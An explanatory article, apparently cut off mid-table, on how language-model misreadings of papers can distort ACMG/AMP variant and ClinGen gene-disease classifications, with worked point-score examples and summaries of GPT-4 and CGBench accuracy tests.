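# Risks of using language models to read the literature for gene and variant classification

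## How genes and variants are classified, and where language models come in

A genetic test compares a person's DNA with a reference sequence and lists the differences, which geneticists call variants. Most variants are harmless, some cause disease, and the effects of a great many are still unknown. Laboratories and expert panels classify variants largely by reading published case reports, family studies and experiments. They grade each piece of evidence by written rules and record a classification, a process geneticists call curation. Curation is slow, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used for parts of it. If a model misreads a paper, the error can therefore change a patient's diagnosis, and it can affect other patients too because laboratories share their classifications through public databases.

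### From a sequencing result to a report

This invented case follows the usual steps. An infant has had repeated severe infections, and a doctor orders a test of the genes behind severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), in which the immune system fails to develop. Software filters out variants that are common in the general population, since they are very unlikely to explain a rare childhood disease. Two rare variants remain, both in *ADA*, a gene for an enzyme that immune cells need. ADA deficiency is recessive, so a child falls ill only when both copies of the gene are faulty. Earlier work has linked one of the variants to the disease, but the laboratory has never seen the other.

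A curator writes the unfamiliar variant's name in standard notation, checks how common it is in population databases, and looks for it in ClinVar (the US National Institutes of Health's public archive of variant classifications) and in the literature. Two papers mention it. In one, biochemists found that the enzyme had almost no activity. The other describes a patient with the same illness who had this variant on one copy of the gene and a known disease-causing variant on the other. The curator assigns each finding a code, combines the codes and classifies the variant as "likely pathogenic". The report to the doctor lists the variant, the condition and the inheritance pattern.

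That verdict is about the variant. Diagnosing the child is a separate step, which the rules do not cover, as Laner (2026) stresses in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) set out the current US standard in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, written for the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and a society of medical geneticists, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). Under this standard, a laboratory may not call a variant pathogenic in one patient and harmless in another, so a mistaken classification applies to everyone who carries the variant.

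### The five classes

The standard has five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a figure that Richards and colleagues call arbitrary. An international cancer guideline had recommended 95%, but the working group thought doctors and patients would accept slightly more error. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) can therefore have anywhere from a 10% to 90% chance of causing disease. VUS is also the default when the evidence meets none of the combining rules or is contradictory.

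The distinction between VUS and likely pathogenic affects the care of patients and their relatives. Richards and colleagues expected doctors to act on a pathogenic result by changing the patient's treatment or surveillance, and by stopping surveillance in relatives who lack the variant. A variant wrongly classified as pathogenic can therefore harm a relative who tested negative. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) advises laboratories to report a VUS when the patient has matching symptoms or family history, and generally to leave it out when they test healthy people. About a third of reports from multi-gene tests contain a VUS. Of the VUS that laboratories later reclassify, 75% to 95% move towards benign.

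### Evidence codes and their strength

The 2015 standard has 28 evidence codes. A code's first letter gives the direction, P for pathogenic or B for benign. The next part gives the default strength: VS for very strong, S for strong, M for moderate, P for supporting. (One benign code, for variants far too common to cause a rare disease, stands alone.) The number is only a label. Four codes show how much depends on reading papers:

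| Code | What the evidence must show | Default strength |
|---|---|---|
| PS3 | A well-established laboratory study finds that the variant damages the gene or its product | Strong |
| BS3 | A well-established laboratory study finds no damage to the protein's function or to splicing | Strong, towards benign |
| PS4 | The variant is much more common in patients than in controls (an odds ratio above 5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1) | Strong; moderate for a very rare variant found in several unrelated patients and in no controls |
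| PM3 | In a recessive disease, a patient has a known pathogenic variant on the other gene copy | Moderate; strong with several such patients |

In the invented case, the enzyme paper supplies PS3, a strong code, and the case report supplies PM3, a moderate one. Together they make the variant "likely pathogenic"; two strong codes would make it "pathogenic". One strong and one supporting benign code make a variant "likely benign". A later adaptation converts the strengths into points, which curators add up.

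A reader can misapply each code in a different way. PM3 applies only if the two variants are on opposite copies of the gene, and establishing this usually requires testing the parents. If both variants are on the same copy, the other copy may be intact and the case is weak evidence. With PS4, a reader may count the same patient twice, because families appear in the literature repeatedly as research groups collaborate or follow them over the years. Richards and colleagues suggest overlapping author lists as the first clue. PS3 requires the reader to judge the experiment. Enzyme activity in a patient's own tissue is better evidence than activity in a protein made in the laboratory, and a test of the protein's full function is better than a test of one step.

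The strength of a code is also less fixed than the table suggests. ClinGen, an NIH-funded consortium whose expert panels classify genes and variants, tightened the rules for using laboratory studies in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019). The strength of this evidence now depends on how well an experiment separates known pathogenic variants from known benign ones. The assay in *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, a study of a breast cancer gene, sorted all 23 control variants correctly (9 benign and 14 pathogenic) but reached only moderate strength, because full strength requires at least 19 of each.

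Expert panels then adapt the codes to particular genes. For the RASopathies, a family of developmental disorders, *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations* caps PS3 at moderate and rules out BS3, because well-known pathogenic variants had looked normal in some of the same assays. *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel* allows BS3 for *ADA*, where measuring the enzyme is highly specific, but not for the other six genes it covers. So a finding that the variant protein behaved normally can count as evidence that a variant is benign in *ADA*, but not in a RASopathy gene. A curator or model that understands the paper can still assign the wrong code without the panel's rules for that gene.

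### The rules now in force

The 2015 standard still applies, but where an expert panel has written specifications for a gene, those are the better guide. For other genes, laboratories use the general codes together with ClinGen's later recommendations. The UK's Association for Clinical Genomic Science publishes its own notes on applying the same codes (ACGS, 2024). *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 64 laboratories used approaches consistent with the standard, but only 36% applied the evidence criteria exactly as written.

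A replacement, version 4.0, exists in draft, and no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The third round of piloting began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), and ClinGen states on the calculator that it is not for clinical use. ACMG (2025) explained in a conference session that the draft keeps the five classes and moves to a points system, with decision trees to guide curators. The draft also takes into account how strongly the gene is linked to the disease and splits VUS into high, middle and low. One aim is to stop curators from counting the same evidence twice.

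In an earlier pilot, *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories classify 30 variants under the draft standards, with about 26 classifications for each variant. On a coarse scale of pathogenic, uncertain or benign, agreement passed 90% for 28 of the 30. But the organisers supplied supporting evidence, including the clinical data, so that differences in access to it would not affect the results. The pilot therefore tested whether people apply the rules alike, and it provides little evidence about whether they would find the same papers.

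### Gene-disease validity

All of this assumes that the gene causes the disease. Richards and colleagues wrote their rules for genes with a definitive role in an inherited disorder and urged caution in applying them to other genes. ClinGen grades the link between gene and disease separately and calls this gene-disease validity.

Curators give points for genetic evidence, such as patients and families with variants in the gene, and for experimental evidence. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) describes 13 categories of experimental evidence, each with a default score and a permitted range. A cell culture model can earn up to 2 points, and a "rescue" in a human, where restoring the gene's function relieves the disease, can earn up to 4. The curator may score above or below the default, for instance because the sample was small or the animal model didn't closely resemble the human disease,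 but must record why. The total helps determine a grade, from limited through moderate and strong to definitive, with separate labels for links that later evidence disputes or refutes.

The grade helps laboratories decide which genes a test should cover, so a wrong grade can affect many variants at once. If the grade is too low, the laboratory may leave the gene off the test and miss every variant in it. If the grade is too high, reports start to include variants in a gene that has nothing to do with the disease.

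### Who decides and who archives

ClinGen's panels work from publications, population databases and laboratory submissions to ClinVar. ClinGen produces no sequencing data itself. Riggs (2026), in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*, counted 45 active expert panels for genes in April 2026 and 76 for variants, 40 of which were fully approved. The variant panels write gene-specific rules, classify difficult variants and settle disagreements between laboratories, through a process that the US Food and Drug Administration recognises. They had classified 5,161 variants by January 2024, according to the ClinGen Consortium (2025) in an article with the same main title, which is a small fraction of the more than four million variants in ClinVar.

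ClinVar stores and displays the classifications that others submit. It accepts the vast majority of submissions, and its staff do not check the classifications. According to ClinVar's documentation, anyone who thinks a record is wrong should submit a competing one, so that the conflict shows and a group such as ClinGen can look into it. The one exception is that ClinVar itself assigns classes to entries from OMIM, a catalogue of genes and genetic conditions, because OMIM sends them without an explicit class. ClinVar chooses the class from key words in the entry's title, and uses "pathogenic" if the title matches none of the listed words.

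Readers judge a ClinVar record largely by its gold stars:

- Four stars mark a classification from a practice guideline.
- Three stars mark one from a ClinGen-approved expert panel.
- Two stars mean that several submitters supplied their criteria and agree.
- One star covers a single submitter who supplied criteria, and also several who supplied criteria but disagree.
- No star means that nobody supplied both a classification and the criteria behind it.

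The stars indicate what kind of review a record has had and do not measure its accuracy. Under ClinVar's rules, a submitter can earn one star by providing a document on its general method and a public contact, without showing its evidence for the variant. Two stars require agreement between submitters, but two laboratories could agree because they relied on the same misread paper. Most variants don't reach two stars because only one laboratory has submitted them, which Mighton and colleagues found was the case for 78% of variants. At three stars, an expert panel's classification becomes the overall classification, whatever other submitters have reported. Their records stay visible but no longer affect the result, which is sensible when the panel is right but makes its errors unusually hard for other submitters to override.

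ClinGen's results also reach many resources besides ClinVar. Riggs lists DECIPHER, another variant database; OMIM and GenCC, which catalogue links between genes and diseases; the genome browsers UCSC and Ensembl; the cancer resource CIViC; MutSpliceDB; commercial interpretation software; and the ACT sheets that ACMG publishes to guide doctors' decisions. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (2026) describes data feeds meant for AI systems as well, so the panels' classifications are becoming input for new AI tools.

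### What a language model can do in this process

A laboratory or panel can hand over a single step or nearly the whole chain.

| Job | What a mistake does |
|---|---|
| Finding papers | Leaves a paper's evidence out of the count |
| Screening abstracts | Delays a relevant paper, or loses it if nobody reads the rejects |
| Matching the variant | Credits this variant with evidence about another, or misses evidence under an old name |
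| Extracting results | Gives a wrong case count, the wrong gene copy or the wrong outcome of an experiment |
| Grading strength | Gives sound evidence too much or too little weight |
| Drafting the summary | Misleads reviewers who rely on it instead of the paper |
| Proposing the class | Puts a wrong verdict in front of the person who signs |

Ranking papers by likely relevance is the only use of a model that can't change the classification, and only if a curator still reads every paper. A bad ranking then just wastes time. But if the curator stops after the top 20 of 200 papers, the ranking determines which evidence is considered, and the variant may not be given PM3 because a case report was ranked 35th. Screening by abstract carries the same risk. Abstracts often omit individual variants, which tend to appear in tables and supplementary files, so a rejection that looks sensible can exclude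 the one patient whose case would have affected the classification.

The jobs from matching to grading directly change the codes. Matching can go wrong because older papers number the positions in a gene differently, and an experiment on the wrong variant may look entirely convincing. A summary changes no code by itself, but it matters because the people who approve the classification may read nothing else.

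Queen and colleagues built their test of language models around the middle rows of the table and left out the search for papers. The model receives the variant, the disease, the inheritance pattern, the full text of a paper and the expert panel's rules, and must choose the evidence code or decide whether the paper meets a given one. For genes, it must extract the experiments and score them. It must also explain its answer, because a model can choose the right code for a wrong reason.

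Laner already advises that, for the last job in the table, proposing the class, laboratories should never uncritically adopt a classification from a database, a paper's summary table or AI interpretation software, and should go back to the underlying evidence. He makes an exception for expert-panel records in ClinVar, which is reasonable as long as the panel's curators have read the papers themselves. If they relied on a model's extracts from the papers, a laboratory that trusts the panel is also trusting the model, probably without knowing it.

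## What one misread paper does to a classification

The *ADA* variant in the invented case had one strong code and one moderate code. Several expert panels now convert codes into points, and on their scale this variant scores 4 + 2 = 6, the minimum for "likely pathogenic". Suppose the curator had overlooked that both of the child's variants were on the same copy of the gene. Then the moderate code would not apply, and the correct total would be 4, which makes the variant a VUS. The effect of a misreading depends on how many points it adds or removes and how close the variant is to a threshold.

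### The points and the formula behind them

Evidence that a variant is pathogenic counts for 1 point if it is supporting, 2 if moderate, 4 if strong and 8 if very strong. Benign evidence counts for the same number of negative points, and curators add up the total. *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation* gives the expert panel's cut-offs for *RS1*, a gene in which faults cause an inherited retinal disease. A total of 10 or more is pathogenic, 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 is a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), −1 to −6 is likely benign, and −7 or below is benign. The panel for *TP53*, a gene in which faults cause Li-Fraumeni syndrome and a high risk of cancer, adopted the same kind of system in *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification*.

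The points come from a probability calculation. In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) asked whether the 2015 rules for combining codes were consistent with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability and updates it with each piece of evidence. The committee behind the 2015 rules had not considered Bayes' rule, but most of the rules fitted it. The rules repeatedly let two codes of one strength replace one code of the next strength up. Bayes' rule combines codes by multiplying their odds, so each step up in strength squares the odds.

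Tavtigian and colleagues set very strong evidence at odds of 350 to 1. Strong evidence is then the square root of 350, about 18.7, moderate about 4.3 and supporting about 2.1. For the prior they took 10%, because a test of several relevant genes might turn up about ten candidate variants, one of them the real cause. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which gives:

odds that the variant is pathogenic = (1/9) × 350^(points/8)

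probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Each extra point roughly doubles the odds that a variant is pathogenic, whatever the odds were before, because the points are an exponent in the formula for the odds. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) made this conversion explicit.

| Points | Odds | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Likely benign |
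| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | VUS |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | VUS |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.68 | VUS |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.81 | VUS |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| 8 | 39 | 0.975 | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 168 | 0.994 | Pathogenic |

These probabilities are less certain than they look. Tavtigian and colleagues chose the 350 because it puts most of the 2015 rules in the right class, not because anyone had measured it in patients, so the 0.90 at 6 points largely reflects that choice. The prior is also open to dispute. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* cites a newer estimate of 4.41% for rare missense variants (those that swap one amino acid for another) in disease genes. With that prior and the same 350, 6 points would give a probability of about 79%, but researchers who use the lower prior also require more evidence for each strength, which offsets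 the difference.

The points and the 2015 rules do not always agree either. When *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* rescored 6,606 variants with points, 299 (4.5%) changed class, including 43 that fell from pathogenic to VUS. In one known mismatch, two strong codes make a variant pathogenic under the 2015 rules but add up to only 8 points, which is likely pathogenic.

### A worked example

A variant might have 4 points: 2 because several unrelated patients carry it (moderate evidence), 1 because it is very rare in the population (supporting), and 1 because software predicts that it damages the protein (supporting). A language model then reads a paper on laboratory tests of this variant and a dozen others. The protein with this variant worked normally, but the model reads the wrong row of the results table and reports that the protein was inactive.

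| What goes into the score | Total | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from this paper | 4 | 0.68 | VUS |
| False PS3, moderate | 6 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| False PS3, strong | 8 | 0.975 | Likely pathogenic |
| Correct BS3, moderate | 2 | 0.32 | VUS |

The first and last rows are both VUS, so a laboratory that never found the paper would issue the same class as one that read it correctly. Only the misreading changes the report. When the direction is wrong, the variant gains 2 points it should not have and keeps 2 it should have lost, and this swing of 4 points multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by 18.7. If both the false code and the true one were strong, the swing would be 8 points and the factor 350, as much as the strongest single code can contribute. If the original 4 points had come from one strong code, a false PS3 at full strength would have made the variant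 "pathogenic" under the 2015 rules.

Some real variants are this close to the threshold. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1*, on a gene linked to childhood glaucoma, lists two with 6 points. One gets 4 of its points from strong evidence under PM3, the code for patients who have a known pathogenic variant on the other copy of the gene. If a reader had counted the same family twice and the evidence supported only moderate strength, the total would be 4.

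One paper can also supply several codes. A report may describe both a patient and an experiment on the same variant, and a model that matches the report to the wrong variant will get both codes wrong. Two false moderate codes raise a variant from 2 points to 6. The formula does not correct for this shared error, because it treats each piece of evidence as independent and multiplies the odds.

It takes even less false evidence to push a variant towards benign. "Likely benign" starts at −1, so a variant with no other evidence reaches it with a single false supporting code, and a variant with 1 point reaches it with a false BS3 at moderate strength. Curators are uneasy about this low threshold. In the pilot of the draft standard by Biesecker and colleagues, more than a fifth of curators disagreed with the resulting class for four of the 30 variants, and three of those four were likely benign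 on −1 point alone. Laboratories often leave likely benign variants out of the report, in which case the doctor never learns that there was a variant to question.

### What the doctor may do with each report

Under the 2015 standard, a VUS should not by itself decide a patient's care (Kanavy, McNulty and colleagues, 2019, *Comparative analysis of functional assay evidence use*), but it can prompt more investigation. Mighton and colleagues list the options: testing the parents, testing affected and healthy relatives, checking whether the variant disrupts splicing, measuring the enzyme, or sharing the data in the hope that another laboratory has seen the variant.

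If the variant in the example were in *BRCA2*, a likely pathogenic report would make much more treatment and testing available. Women with a pathogenic *BRCA2* variant have an average lifetime risk of about 69% for breast cancer and 17% for ovarian cancer. According to *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, doctors can offer carriers intensified screening, preventive surgery and PARP inhibitor drugs, and can test relatives who have no symptoms. A patient could therefore have healthy tissue removed because of a variant that, on a correct reading of the paper in the example, had about a one in three chance of being harmful. Her doctors may also stop looking for the real cause of the cancers in her family.

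### Why strength matters as much as direction

A reader can get an experiment's result right and still give it too many points. For example, Kanavy and colleagues describe 14 missense variants in *CDH1*, a gene linked to an inherited stomach cancer, that had each looked abnormal in at least two published experiments. The expert panel declined to use those experiments as evidence, in part because none of the 14 variants appeared in a large database of *CDH1* variants from people with the disease. The experiments had also compared each variant only with the normal protein, not with variants already known to be pathogenic or benign. A model that summarised these papers accurately and proposed PS3 at its default strength would have added 4 points where the panel added none.

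Brnich and colleagues wrote their rules to prevent this kind of mistake. The 2015 standard treated a well-established experiment as strong evidence by default, whereas the newer rules have curators start from no evidence and work upwards. Curators first establish how the gene causes disease, since an assay for lost function is of little use if the disease comes from an overactive protein. Next they decide which general types of assay suit that mechanism. Then they check how well the particular experiment was validated before applying its result to the variant.

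| What the experiment includes | Strength it can earn |
|---|---|
| No normal and abnormal controls, or no replicates | Usually none |
| Controls and replicates, but at most 10 variants of known class | Supporting (1 point) |
| At least 11 variants of known class, both pathogenic and benign, without formal statistics | Moderate (2 points) |
| Enough known variants to calculate the odds of pathogenicity | Whatever the odds support |

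The last row uses a figure called OddsPath, which expresses how far an assay result should shift the odds:

OddsPath = [P2 × (1 − P1)] / [(1 − P2) × P1]

P1 is the share of pathogenic variants among the known variants tested, and P2 is their share among those with a given result, such as "abnormal". An OddsPath above 2.1 counts as supporting evidence, above 4.3 as moderate, above 18.7 as strong and above 350 as very strong. These are the same values as in the points formula. The cut-offs for benign evidence are the reciprocals, so strong benign evidence requires an OddsPath below 0.053.

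A flawless assay would give infinite odds, which no small experiment can justify. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one imaginary misclassified variant to the group. The flawless *BRCA2* assay described earlier had 14 pathogenic and 9 benign controls, so P1 is 14/23. Adding one imaginary benign variant to the abnormal results makes P2 14/15 and the OddsPath 9, which is moderate evidence. For a normal result, the same method gives 1/14, or 0.071, which is also moderate. With this correction, the OddsPath for an abnormal result from a perfect assay equals the number of benign controls, so strong evidence requires 19 of them. With ten more benign controls, an abnormal result in this assay would earn twice as many points, even if the data on the variant under review stayed the same.

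The study tested 54 VUS and could reclassify 45 as likely benign and 4 as likely pathogenic. Three variants at one position in the protein severely impaired its function in the assay but remained VUS, because the assay counted only as moderate evidence and the recommended prediction software pointed towards benign. Someone who read only the abstract, which describes a "marked functional deficiency" for these variants, could easily assume that they had been classified as harmful.

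A language model or a hurried curator can easily miss the facts that determine the strength of the evidence, because they are usually not in the sentence that reports the result. The number of controls may be in the methods or a supplementary table. Brnich and colleagues also let analysts pool controls from several papers that used the same type of assay, so the total may not be in the paper being read. Wording can also mislead, because an author may call a variant pathogenic based on a cell culture result, which doesn't show that the variant causes disease in people. Brnich and colleagues therefore recommend "functionally abnormal" over "deleterious" or "pathogenic" for assay results.

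The strength of the evidence sometimes depends on one number. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* measured variants in *SCN5A*, a gene linked to the heart rhythm disorder Brugada syndrome, and converted each result into a score. A score of −4 or lower counts as strong evidence of pathogenicity (PS3), a score between −4 and −3 as moderate, and a score between −3 and −2 as supporting. A score between −2 and −1 counts as supporting evidence that the variant is benign, and anything higher as moderate evidence that it is benign. Misreading −1.4 as −4.1 would change the result's contribution from −1 point to 4, enough to raise a variant's total from 2 points to 7.

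Finding more experiments does not always add points. If two assays agree, curators use the strength of the better validated one. If two equally well validated assays conflict, they use neither. Brnich and colleagues could not agree on whether results from different types of assay may be added together, because it is hard to establish that two assays measure independent functions. A model that assigns a code to each paper separately and then sums them will overcount the evidence. Kanavy and colleagues found that even expert panels cited some assays in their pilot classifications that did not meet the panels' own requirements.

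### The same error in a gene's score

ClinGen scores gene-disease validity separately from the variant points above. A total of up to 6 points is limited, 7 to 11 is moderate, and 12 or more is strong, or definitive once the finding has held up over time. Experimental evidence can contribute at most 6 points.

Suppose a gene has 4 points from patients and 1 from an experiment, so its link to the disease is graded limited. A language model extracts two cell culture studies and gives each 1 point, but one study used a different gene from the same family, and the other reported the same cells as the study already counted. The total rises from 5 to 7, which lifts the grade to moderate. A single misread "rescue" experiment could have the same effect. In a gene with 10 points, the same 2 false points would lift the grade from moderate to strong. Because experimental points are capped, experiments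 alone can't take a gene beyond limited, so the vulnerable genes are those with some genuine patient evidence.

Mighton and colleagues call genes graded limited or below "genes of uncertain significance". They advise laboratories to report a VUS in such a gene only if the gene is a strong candidate for the patient's disease and there is evidence that the variant itself is harmful, and to label the finding clearly. Once the gene is graded moderate, those restrictions no longer apply. If a laboratory tests 5,000 patients a year and 2% of them have a rare variant in the gene, the two miscounted experiments lead the laboratory to report a doubtful finding to as many as 100 families a year.

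### When laboratories share the same mistake

When two laboratories classify a variant separately and agree, the agreement is reassuring because both are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each misreads a given paper 5% of the time, independently, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they use the same model with similar instructions, the figure could be close to 5%. In general, for an error rate e and a correlation r between the two laboratories' errors:

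chance that both are wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

If two readings of a paper each have a 5% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is about 2.6%, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent. Two wrong readings can differ, but two copies of one model will probably give the same wrong answer.

The classifications in ClinVar don't show whether laboratories agreed independently or made the same error, so a shared error can earn two stars as easily as a sound classification. A shared error also removes the conflict that would have prompted someone to look again. Laboratories were never fully independent, because they read the same papers, apply the same codes and can see one another's entries. Using the same language model makes them less independent, and the model can repeat one kind of mistake, such as treating every reduced enzyme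 activity as strong evidence, across thousands of variants.

Most variants in ClinVar were submitted by a single laboratory, so there is no second opinion for a misread paper to distort. But this also means that the laboratory's own reviewers are the main check on the model.

### How much error remains after review

The simplest estimate of what gets past those reviewers is:

residual error = model error rate × share of those errors that reviewers miss

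As an illustration, if a model misreads 10% of papers and reviewers miss 30% of the misreadings, 3% of papers are recorded incorrectly. Multiplying the two rates is exact when the reviewers' miss rate is measured on the same errors as the misreading rate, made by the same model on the same kind of papers. It goes wrong when the rates come from different settings.

Suppose a model makes obvious errors on 8% of papers and subtle errors on another 2%, and reviewers miss a tenth of the obvious errors and nine-tenths of the subtle ones. After review, errors remain for 2.6% of papers (0.8% obvious and 1.8% subtle), so reviewers miss 26% of errors overall. If a better model makes the same subtle errors but no obvious ones, its error rate before review is 2%. The rate after review is 1.8%, not the roughly 0.5% predicted by applying the old 26% miss rate, because reviewers miss most subtle errors.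 It could be higher still, since reviewers may check less carefully once a model is usually right.

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly overrule 1% of the model's correct answers, the error rate in the first example rises by 0.9 percentage points. The formula also covers only one paper at a time. If a variant's classification depends on five papers, each with an independent 3% chance of a surviving error, the chance of at least one error is about 14%. Many of those errors won't change the class, but even a small one could if the variant has 5 or 6 points.

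Papers that the model never retrieved are the hardest errors to catch. A reviewer can check a summary against the paper it came from, but even a careful reviewer will miss nearly all omissions if they read only what the model supplies.

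## Tests in which the model is given the right paper

Researchers can test how well a model reads papers, without testing whether it can find them, by giving it a paper that curators have already read, naming the variant or gene, and comparing its answer with the curators'. This measures the model's error rate before anyone reviews its answers. Most laboratories would give a model a harder task, because nobody would have picked out the paper first.

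### GPT-4 and laboratory experiments

One early test came from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group whose laboratory classifies variants for patients. In *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*, Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could find and sort the results of laboratory experiments on a variant. *NEJM AI* published the work in 2024. The models date from 2023, so the accuracy results are out of date, but few later tests have repeated their runs as thoroughly.

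The team developed two prompts using 45 articles, each paired with one variant and labelled by a geneticist or genetic counsellor. In the first, the team asked GPT-4 for all the experimental evidence on the variant, or a statement that there was none. Variants are named inconsistently in papers, so the program could repeat this prompt with up to three versions of the name. If GPT-4 found evidence, the team used the second prompt to ask whether the evidence pointed towards pathogenic, pointed towards benign, or was intermediate or inconclusive.

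The final test used 72 new pairs. GPT-4 received the text, tables and figure legends, but no figures or supplementary files, and the team left out articles whose evidence on the variant appeared only in the missing parts. In 20 runs of GPT-4 Turbo (released in November 2023), the first prompt recognised 92.2% of the articles with evidence (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 92.0% of those without (its specificity). When it reported no evidence, it was wrong about one time in seven.

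The second prompt made more mistakes. These counts add up all 20 runs:

| GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Experts: pathogenic | Experts: intermediate or inconclusive | Experts: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 233 | 82 | 0 |
| Intermediate or inconclusive | 26 | 304 | 21 |
| Benign | 0 | 47 | 154 |

GPT-4 Turbo never mistook a damaging result for a harmless one or the reverse. Its most common error was to classify an unclear result as clear, which it did 129 times. It made the opposite error 47 times. About a quarter of its "pathogenic" answers were for experiments that experts had judged intermediate or inconclusive. Such an error could add a false PS3, but would have a smaller effect than reversing a result.

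The table counts the same articles 20 times, so the absence of reversals is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 22 articles had a clearly pathogenic or benign result, and zero reversals in 22 articles is compatible with a true reversal rate as high as 13%.

### Variation between identical runs, and drift

GPT-4 gave Aronson and colleagues different answers to the same prompts about the same articles, so they needed more than the single run of the test set they had assumed would be enough. The answers varied even though the team had set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a response, to zero. They still varied after the team also fixed the seed of the random number generator.

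Some measures varied much more between runs than others. Over the last 20 runs, the sensitivity of the first prompt had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while the share of "benign" answers that were correct averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. One run could easily show 68% and the next 85%, so a laboratory that tested the model only once might approve or reject it by chance.

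The same variation between runs can affect a single patient. If a variant is 2 points short of likely pathogenic, the model's reading of a borderline experiment could leave it a VUS in one run and make it likely pathogenic in the next. The doctor who receives the report can't tell that a second run would have given the other result.

The team also looked for drift, a change over time in a model's answers to the same input. It ran the test set a total of 29 times across three versions of GPT-4 between December 2023 and February 2024. Performance appeared to shift until 22 January and then settle.

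The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for random variation. GPT-4 Turbo had only two runs before 22 January, and Aronson and colleagues updated their own software around 18 January, when they also became able to fix the seed. They acknowledged that random variation might explain the apparent drift. Their practical worry doesn't depend on these runs, because a hospital usually reaches a model through a vendor's cloud service, and the vendor can change parts of that service without the hospital knowing. The team advised laboratories to measure random variation before adopting a model and to monitor for drift afterwards.

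The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could help curators choose which articles to read first, but could not determine what an article showed. When the model reported no evidence, it was right 86.3% of the time, and this would have to be nearly 100% for leaving articles unread to be acceptable.

### Choosing an evidence code

Sorting experiments into three groups is simpler than what a curator does, which is to apply a particular panel's rules and choose a code. Queen and colleagues tested this harder job in October 2025 with CGBench, which uses the published decisions of ClinGen's curators as its answer key. It has three tasks:

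| Task | Items tested | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scoring | 205 | Which evidence code the paper supports for this variant |
| Evidence verification | 242 | Whether the paper meets one given code |
| Evidence extraction | 336 | Which experiments in the paper link the gene to the disease, and how many points each deserves |

For evidence scoring, each model received the panel's whole list of codes, including those that never depend on papers. Queen and colleagues sampled five answers per item. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest precision, the share of suggested codes that the curators had also assigned, at 0.42. Random guessing would have scored 0.04. DeepSeek R1 had the highest recall, the share of the curators' codes that a model found, at 0.52.

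Models were much better at telling pathogenic evidence from benign. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.86 on direction alone, compared with 0.52 for guessing. About one in seven of its suggested directions was wrong, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had made no such reversals in its easier test. When a suggestion had to match the curators on both direction and default strength, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.52, the highest of the eight models.

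A wrong code can lead a curator to count evidence twice, even if it points in the right direction and gives the same number of points. For example, a model might file a patient under PS4, the code for variants that are more common in patients, when the case belongs under PM3. A curator who later adds PM3 may then count the same patient again.

Including examples in the prompt helped the models. Queen and colleagues added up to 30 past ClinGen decisions, with the curators' explanations but without the papers. Llama 4 and o4-mini got better at choosing exact codes with each addition, although the gains became small after 20 examples. GPT-4o did best with 20 examples and got worse with 30.

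### Accepting codes that the paper does not meet

Evidence verification looks easier, because the model only has to answer "met" or "not met". The curators had judged 43.4% of the codes met, which is 105 of the 242. GPT-4o accepted 80% of the met codes but rejected only 44% of the unmet ones. In whole numbers:

| | Curators: met | Curators: not met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 84 | 76 |
| GPT-4o rejects | 21 | 61 |

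GPT-4o accepted 160 codes and was right about 84 of them, or 52%. Someone who accepted every code without opening a paper would have been right 43% of the time. GPT-4o's acceptance raised the odds that a code was met by a factor of only about 1.4. Its rejections were more informative, since 61 of 82 were correct.

The 52% figure depends on how many of the codes are really met. If a laboratory asked GPT-4o about every code for every paper, perhaps only 20% of the codes would be met, and at the same error rates 26% of the acceptances would be right. That share would be higher if the laboratory asked about a code only when a curator already suspected that it applied.

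The other seven models had the same problem to different degrees. In this table the last column follows from the two before it and the 43.4% of codes that were met:

| Model and release date | Curators' exact codes found | Met codes accepted | Unmet codes rejected | Acceptances that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 43% | 80% | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 34% | 66% | 60% | 56% |
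| Qwen2.5 72B, September 2024 | 32% | 53% | 51% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 52% | 80% | 43% | 52% |
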